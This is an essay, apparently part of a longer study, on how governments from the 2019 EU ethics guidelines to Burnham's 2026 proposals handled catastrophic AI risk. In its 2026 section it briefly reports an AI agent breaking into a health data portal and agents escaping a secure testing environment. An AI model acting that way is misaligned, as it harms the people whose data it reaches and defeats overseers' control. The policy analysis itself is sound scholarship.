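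CSER researchers Avin and Belfield did not mention section 5.5 in their submission, though CSER might have been expected to defend it. They wrote about security, drawing on a 2018 report about how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI over the next five years. They suggested mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended, "red teams" of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and security features built into AI chips. They also thought governments might sometimes monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI, as they already monitor fissile material.

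Some of these measures could also help against a loss of control, but Avin and Belfield did not make that case, and they warned against talking about AI in terms of a "robot apocalypse". This fits the caution the AI risk community showed elsewhere. Avin and Belfield may also have thought that Tallinn could raise long-term risk inside the group, and that practical suggestions were a better use of a written submission.

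### What was left in April 2019

The group presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises their seven requirements, which include human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency and fairness. The final text kept a few general sentences on long-term concerns and called for regular assessment of them, so Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the change when they wrote that the section on long-term risk had disappeared completely. But the group had removed the three examples from the main text, along with the explanation of how a self-improving system might go wrong and the request for investment. A footnote now listed general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence as things that some people considered long-term concerns and many others thought unrealistic.

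According to Smuha, this subject caused more argument than any other. The members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines. Most accepted that long-term risks in general were worth assessing, but the members disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were real examples.

Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. This is the only account of the threat, and they do not say who told them about it. They had interviewed Metzinger at length, and he was on the losing side. The story is still plausible, because Floridi had argued in a 2016 essay in the magazine *Aeon* that machines with true intelligence were logically possible but utterly implausible.

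A month after the guidelines came out, Floridi defended them against Metzinger and other critics in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He answered the charges that they were toothless and unoriginal, and said they would help shape EU law. He did not discuss the long-term section or any threat to leave. Dignum's reasons are harder to establish, because Klöver and Fanta say only that the passage went too far for some members.

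Dignum and Floridi had both helped to write *AI4People*, which advised "capability caution" and which the expert group drew on for its own principles. They could apparently accept a general warning about powerful future AI but not a list of specific scenarios. Smuha says roughly the same about the group as a whole.

### The dispute over red lines

The group also argued over whether to declare some uses of AI unacceptable. It had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines". They held several workshops and proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that don't disclose that they are AI.

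After several meetings, Ala-Pietilä told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, EUobserver reports. Metzinger recalled the industry members saying, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, blamed the loss of the term "red lines" in particular on the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

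The companies had a clear interest in opposing the red lines, since each would have put a possible product off limits. They could also argue that high standards in Europe might drive research to countries with lower ones, a possibility Metzinger himself accepted in *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre.

Industry did not get everything it wanted. When Google's representative suggested copying part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the document, other members refused. The final guidelines also state that some fundamental rights are absolute, and that nobody should proceed with a system in a given form if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off. So Metzinger's complaint that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles was not quite true. But the guidelines left companies to decide for themselves whether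 an acceptable trade-off existed, which was a much weaker restriction than a list of forbidden uses.

Some of the red lines reappeared in later proposals. In June 2019 the group recommended that the EU explore binding rules on the critical concerns, and in 2021 the Commission proposed banning social scoring by governments. The Commission's proposal left out autonomous weapons, an omission Metzinger attributed to the arms lobby.

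### Who removed what

Critics' accounts can give the impression that companies removed both the red lines and the warning about general AI. Metzinger added to this impression in an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, published the day the guidelines came out or soon after. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", though still the best in the world, and complained that they "ignore long-term risks". He also accused industry in the article of using debates about ethics to delay regulation.

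Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, had worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines late in the drafting, but none of it was kept. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström endorsed Metzinger's criticism of industry and quoted his remark that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". In these pieces, neither of them described a company asking for that passage to be removed.

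The evidence suggests that lobbying did not cause the removal of long-term risk. Smuha writes that disagreements about general AI often did not follow interest groups at all. The two members whom Klöver and Fanta name were both academics. The timing also differed. The section already had the milder title "critical concerns" by December 2018, while the dispute about general AI went on until March 2019. Companies also had little to fear from a paragraph that asked for more research on machines nobody could yet build.

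Companies might still have had an indirect influence. EUobserver reports that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. Floridi replied that funders had no influence on his research or advice. Google may well not have wanted the passage removed, since its sister company DeepMind had worked on the problem with Bostrom's institute.

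Disbelief is the better explanation, and the footnote more or less states it, but it doesn't fully explain a threat to resign. The draft already called these scenarios speculative and improbable, so a sceptic could have accepted the paragraph as a harmless concession to colleagues. If the report is right, Dignum and Floridi must have thought the paragraph would do some damage. They may have feared that a document that discussed conscious machines would look silly, or that it would distract readers from harms already happening. No member has said publicly which it was.

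The people who wanted to keep the passage were less determined. Any of them could have attached a dissenting opinion or made the same threat to leave, but all 52 members signed without dissent. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, and he evidently thought the guidelines were worth having without the passage. When he looked back in 2021 on the proposals he had lost, he talked about university chairs in applied ethics and about autonomous weapons.

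The removal is also the best evidence that AI ethicists sometimes kept catastrophic risk out of an official text, rather than just taking up officials' time with other subjects. But the passage's main defender was also an ethicist. The field was divided, and because the group decided by consensus, the members who objected most strongly got their way.

### How far the case can be generalised

The AI HLEG was unusual in that 52 people with conflicting interests had to agree on an ethics text in nine months. Officials wrote the American report of 2016 and the British strategy of 2021 and did not need every outside expert to sign. Both documents kept their passages on superintelligence or general AI. The EU case therefore suggests that a large committee will tend to drop a subject on which experts are bitterly split. It is much weaker evidence about governments where nobody tried to include the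 subject, a group that may well include China and most of the others.

Keeping section 5.5 would probably have changed little. The guidelines did influence EU policy, and the preamble to the AI Act of 2024 refers to them. But when the Commission drafted the Act in 2021, it used only five of the group's seven requirements. It left out social and environmental well-being as "too vague for a legal act", according to EUobserver. A paragraph about black swans and the very distant future would have been even harder to turn into law.

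## What the changes of course from 2023 to 2026 show

Governments moved towards catastrophic risk in 2023 and away from it in 2025. Britain, at least, returned to it in late 2026. Each move is a rough test of the explanations. If governments took up the subject after a suspected obstacle disappeared, the obstacle probably mattered. If they did nothing, something else must have been holding them back.

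### Eight weeks in the spring of 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 29 March 2023 | Britain publishes a white paper on AI regulation that puts growth first |
| Late March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems |
| 24 April | Britain announces a £100 million taskforce |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google |
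| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of three AI companies mention "existential threats" in a joint statement |
| 30 May | The same three company heads sign the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety and turns the taskforce towards safety |
| 26 October | Sunak speaks about losing control of superintelligence |
| 30 October | President Biden orders developers of the most advanced systems to report training runs and safety tests |
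| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

ChatGPT alone did not change British policy. The government published the white paper 17 weeks after ChatGPT's release. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that leaving the EU had freed the country to become "an AI superpower", and that the government did not intend to legislate at first. Ritchie and colleagues note that the government admitted language models had improved faster than expected, but thought it "premature" to regulate them specifically. A white paper takes months to draft and clear, so this one may partly reflect what officials thought in January.

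It did mention the risk, and CSER, the Cambridge centre, welcomed its promise that a new central team would watch for unlikely but severe dangers, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". Much like the sentence in the 2021 strategy, this acknowledged the risk without attaching a rule to it. The government first announced the taskforce as a way to secure "sovereign capabilities" and spread the use of reliable models, not as a response to catastrophic risk, and modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines.

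In May 2023, Sunak added existential risk to his AI policy but kept its emphasis on growth and light regulation. Eight weeks after the white paper, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Two days later he met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) opens with growth and Britain's hopes of becoming a "science and technology superpower". On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch".

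The obvious difference between March and late May is who was speaking about the danger. The open letter and Hinton's resignation made it respectable for AI researchers to warn of it. The company heads then took the warning to the prime minister in person and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. The House of Lords committee had already proposed a summit on AI ethics in 2018, to take place in London by the end of 2019, but nobody had acted on the idea in the five years since.

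A summit also suited a government that wanted growth. Sunak argued in his October speech that leading the world in safe AI would attract "even more of the new jobs and investment", as reported in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. Ministers had made the same argument for ethics in 2018. Safety became easier for them to adopt once they could present it as an industry in which Britain might succeed.

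The warnings alone cannot explain the change, because similar warnings had been made for nine years without much effect. ChatGPT had also been out for four months without much effect. Once both were present, the change came within eight weeks, probably because ChatGPT made the warnings believable and ministers learned from the warnings what ChatGPT might lead to.

### Why 2023 is hard to read

At least five suspected causes changed within a few months of one another:

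- AI could visibly do many kinds of task, and anyone with a web browser could check.
- Eminent researchers said publicly that it might end in catastrophe.
- The leading companies said so too, and wanted to talk to governments about it.
- The public had heard of the technology, and more than half of Americans were already worried about it.
- Specialists began to propose rules for "frontier" models, the few most capable ones. Because these needed enormous computing power, a government could regulate a handful of developers and leave everyone else alone. The EU later set its threshold at 10^25 calculations in training.

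Five causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. Before ChatGPT, roughly none of the five were present for governments, and by November 2023 all of them were. The record therefore covers only two of the 32 combinations and includes no case in which only one cause changed.

Sunak was discussing existential threats in May 2023, before proposals for frontier rules became common that summer. A shortage of policy options therefore cannot have been what kept prime ministers silent, though it may explain why Sunak then created an institute to test models but proposed no binding rules. He said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

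AI itself had grown much more steadily than policy had changed. In September, Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chairman, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Large language models*, 2023) that the computing power available to a single model had risen 100 million times in a decade, or about sixfold every year. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligence had gone from $20 million to $20 billion, roughly doubling every year. At the same hearing, Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute said that researchers had known these models for some time, and that what mattered was their arrival in "the public consciousness". Officials seem to have reacted when AI became visible, some years after it had begun to improve quickly.

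Voters probably had little to do with it. A week before the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023). He thought that Sunak might want a legacy, with perhaps less than a year left as prime minister. But he also thought that Sunak should be taken at his word, because the summit was "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner".

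Critics who wanted attention for present harms could not stop it either. Computer Weekly reported that several speakers on a panel the day before Sunak's speech complained about the emphasis on extinction. Gina Neff of Cambridge said the summit would ignore who gains economic power from AI. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that released its models openly, objected to a focus on "a small basket of speculative risks". Sunak went ahead and gave the new institute risks to study that ranged from bias to the most extreme.

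Officials kept the older framing even when alarm about AI was at its height. The government's discussion paper for the summit listed the loss of human control among the dangers, but it named as the "overarching risk" a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits. At Bletchley, 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the EU, agreed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted by the House of Lords Library, Parliament's research service.

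The events of 2023 most strengthen the explanation based on expert advice, because ministers changed their language within weeks of the experts changing theirs. The AI risk community's caution also looks more important than before, since a public demand reached Parliament within days, although ChatGPT's release helped. The explanations based on voters and departmental remits look weaker. So does the idea that company lobbying had kept extinction off the agenda, because company heads helped to put it there. Lobbying remains a possible reason for the lack of binding rules.

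### The return to competitiveness in 2025

The first full edition of Bengio's annual review of AI risks came out on 29 January 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, the review found that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the abilities they would need to undermine human oversight. By then, many researchers also expected human-level AI sooner than they had before. If governments acted on expert belief, we would expect them to have done more in 2025 than in 2023.

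They did less. Twelve days after the review, the next full summit in the series opened in Paris, with "Action" replacing "Safety" in its name. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." President Trump had revoked Biden's order three weeks earlier, on his first day in office. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which dealt mainly with innovation, inclusion and sustainability. That week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

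In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggested three reasons for the change: new governments, more urgent competing priorities, and a stronger sense that countries were in a race. Weakening evidence of danger was not among them. By then she worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that wanted more action on extreme risks, so she had no reason to flatter the officials concerned.

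Some people welcomed the change. MacCarthy (2025) argued in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that fear of extinction had always distracted governments from "real and urgent risks", such as disinformation, cyber attacks and amateurs building biological weapons. He thought that after the warnings of 2023 policymakers were "embarrassed to be seen validating these science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them, and adopted the vague term "AI safety" to cover both kinds of concern. He cites no testimony from policymakers, though his account fits the jokes and apologies of earlier years.

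His case is narrower than its title suggests. One of the risks he considers real, a biological weapon, is itself catastrophic because it could kill millions of people. He wanted governments to drop only their concern about AI escaping human control. British policy still addressed that concern, because the renamed institute kept one team working on controlling AI systems and another on aligning them with human intentions.

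Britain's promised AI law, which was never written, reveals more than the change of name. In November 2023 Peter Kyle, then Labour's opposition technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" for warning of national security risks and then refusing to act. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. Kyle became technology secretary that July, and within months he said that government needed "a sense of humility" towards companies that spent more on innovation than the British state. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, and in December Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking of action in specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

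Kyle had not announced any change of mind about the danger, but he had moved from opposition, where he could criticise the government without risk, into office, where a strict law might cost Britain foreign investment. Ritchie and colleagues consider this one possible reason for the delay. Matt Clifford's role changed in a similar way. He had led the preparations for Bletchley, and the new government then asked him to write its plan for getting more economic benefit from AI, published in January 2025.

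Belief alone could still explain the changes of course if the beliefs that matter are those of ministers, not scientists, because the ministers had changed. This argument works well for Washington, where Trump replaced Biden, but is weaker for London. The House of Lords Library notes that both Labour and Conservative governments acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, and Labour kept funding research on it.

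The explanation based on policy levers also fits this result poorly. In early 2025 governments had institutes that could test models, thresholds for identifying the most powerful ones, and written safety commitments that companies had made at a second summit, in Seoul. They were less willing to use such tools than in 2023, even though they had more of them. The events of 2025 therefore most strengthen the explanations based on national rivalry and the fear of losing investment, and most weaken those based on expert belief alone.

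### The House of Lords in January 2026

The House of Lords debated superintelligence repeatedly in the first weeks of 2026. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had prompted the first debate with a speech in October 2025. He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore the chance that AI systems might one day evade human control.

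Twelve peers from at least four parties spoke before the minister did on 8 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and seek an international ban. But Baroness Bennett, of the Green Party, thought there was a great deal of hype about general AI and talked mostly about power cuts.

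On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked for an international moratorium. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he borrowed an argument from another peer, Baroness Harding, about the Warnock committee, which considered the ethics of embryo research in the early 1980s. The committee proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old, when scientists could keep one alive for only about two days. Parliament could therefore set a limit before the technology reached it.

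This is a good answer to officials who say they cannot make rules for a machine that does not exist. The comparison fails, though, because anyone can count days, while peers in these debates could not agree on a definition of general AI. Three days earlier, in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government had told Hunt, in reply to a question, that both the definition and the feasibility of superintelligence were matters of debate.

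Other speakers doubted that a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, called it "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because Trump would stand in the way. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought it unenforceable. He wanted the government to consider giving the AI Security Institute legal powers to make companies submit their models for testing.

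The ministers acknowledged the danger. Lord Leong told the first debate that some experts expected general AI by 2030, a date that would have surprised officials in 2016. Baroness Lloyd, answering Hunt, said that the institute was tracking abilities that could help AI escape human control, and that the government was supporting £15 million of research on the problem. She then said that pursuing Britain's ambition to lead in developing and using AI would "keep us safest of all" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The trade publication MLex interpreted this the same evening as a way of dismissing the moratorium (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

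Her argument has some force for a country that builds the leading models, since it can decide how to build them, but Britain mostly doesn't build them. Leong had conceded three weeks earlier that American companies were the main providers of such models, and the £500 million he offered British start-ups would not change that soon. Every other country could also make the same argument just as well, and if they all accepted it, they would all move faster on AI.

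On 3 February Leong went further on timing, telling peers that some experts believed AI might exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He was just as cautious about the response, promising to legislate where necessary, but "without stifling innovation and keeping the United Kingdom globally competitive" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

These debates are a fairly good test of the ridicule explanation, because so many people were now willing to discuss extinction in Parliament. Some embarrassment remained. Hunt assured his colleagues that he was no Luddite, and two speakers in the earlier debate made similar denials for themselves or the scientists. But nobody dismissed the subject as ridiculous, and policy still did not change. Fear of ridicule may explain why politicians were once silent, but not why they did so little after they began to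 speak.

The debates are also a test of the claim that advocates had been too timid. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians and helped both Fairfax and Hunt. It had a simple demand and people in Parliament to make it, both of which the AI risk community had lacked before 2023. In January 2026 this was enough to get debates but not a law.

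### The incidents of 2026 and Burnham's call

Whittlestone had predicted that an incident, perhaps a startling new ability or a well-known failure, might revive politicians' interest. There were many candidates from the summer of 2026 onward. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent, a system that acts on a computer by itself, broke into an Australian health data portal in June and that Australia's government learned of it only in September. Later in September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure testing environment and that the company was pausing training for the second time.

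British ministers became more worried about AI, but at first not about extinction. In late September a former Anthropic employee wrote, in a post seen 175 million times, that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When Ahmed (2026) asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about this in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, Narayan said the government had to take such warnings seriously and that testing was "clearly insufficient". But he was much more concerned about cyber attacks, and thought the logical steps from AI disobeying people to an existential threat were "quite significant and severe".

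Nine weeks later his prime minister was speaking differently. Andy Burnham, who had taken office that summer, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wanted other governments to agree on four safeguards:

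- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to have these adopted as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

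In the previous week, someone had attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, and Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. Later that week, the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to him (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times reports that they warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. CNA reports that he told MPs that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global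 action*, 2026).

The attack is poor evidence for the danger Burnham was describing, because if people used AI to break into a ministry, they were in control of the AI. But the attack was a disaster that had already happened to his own government, and officials find it much easier to plan for disasters that have already happened, as they had with Iceland's volcanoes.

The letter may matter more to the argument because it came from the institute. Sunak created the institute in 2023, and it outlasted both his government and the change of mood in 2025, still producing assessments while ministers talked about growth. When a prime minister wanted to know how worried to be, an official body had the job of telling him. No such body existed in 2021, and a promise to take general AI seriously had produced no results. Remits therefore did little to constrain ministers in 2023, but since then they have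 helped to keep the subject under discussion.

Britain still has little power to act on AI risks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The government had said in January 2025 that it intended to give the institute a basis in law. Burnham's four safeguards are proposals to other countries, and Business Quarter reports that he has indicated international principles should come before a British bill. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) notes that the summit where he hopes to secure the safeguards is not until November 2027.

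The same year's events had no such effect on the White House, even though it was closer to the evidence than the British government was, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax. Ahmed reports that in September Trump said the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win at AI, and warned that restraining American laboratories would help China. His officials reportedly told G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global rules.

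Visible incidents seem to have helped change the British government's mind but not the American government's. The British case supports the explanation that officials wait for evidence, since Burnham acted after an attack that Lloyd and Leong had not had to answer for in January. But Britain had also changed its prime minister in between, and nobody can say what his predecessor would have done. The American case supports the explanation based on national rivalry, because the country with the biggest lead had the most to lose by slowing down. Both cases count against the explanation that governments thought advanced AI was far off. By 2026 ministers in London had been told that general AI might be four years away, and they still put growth first for most of that year.
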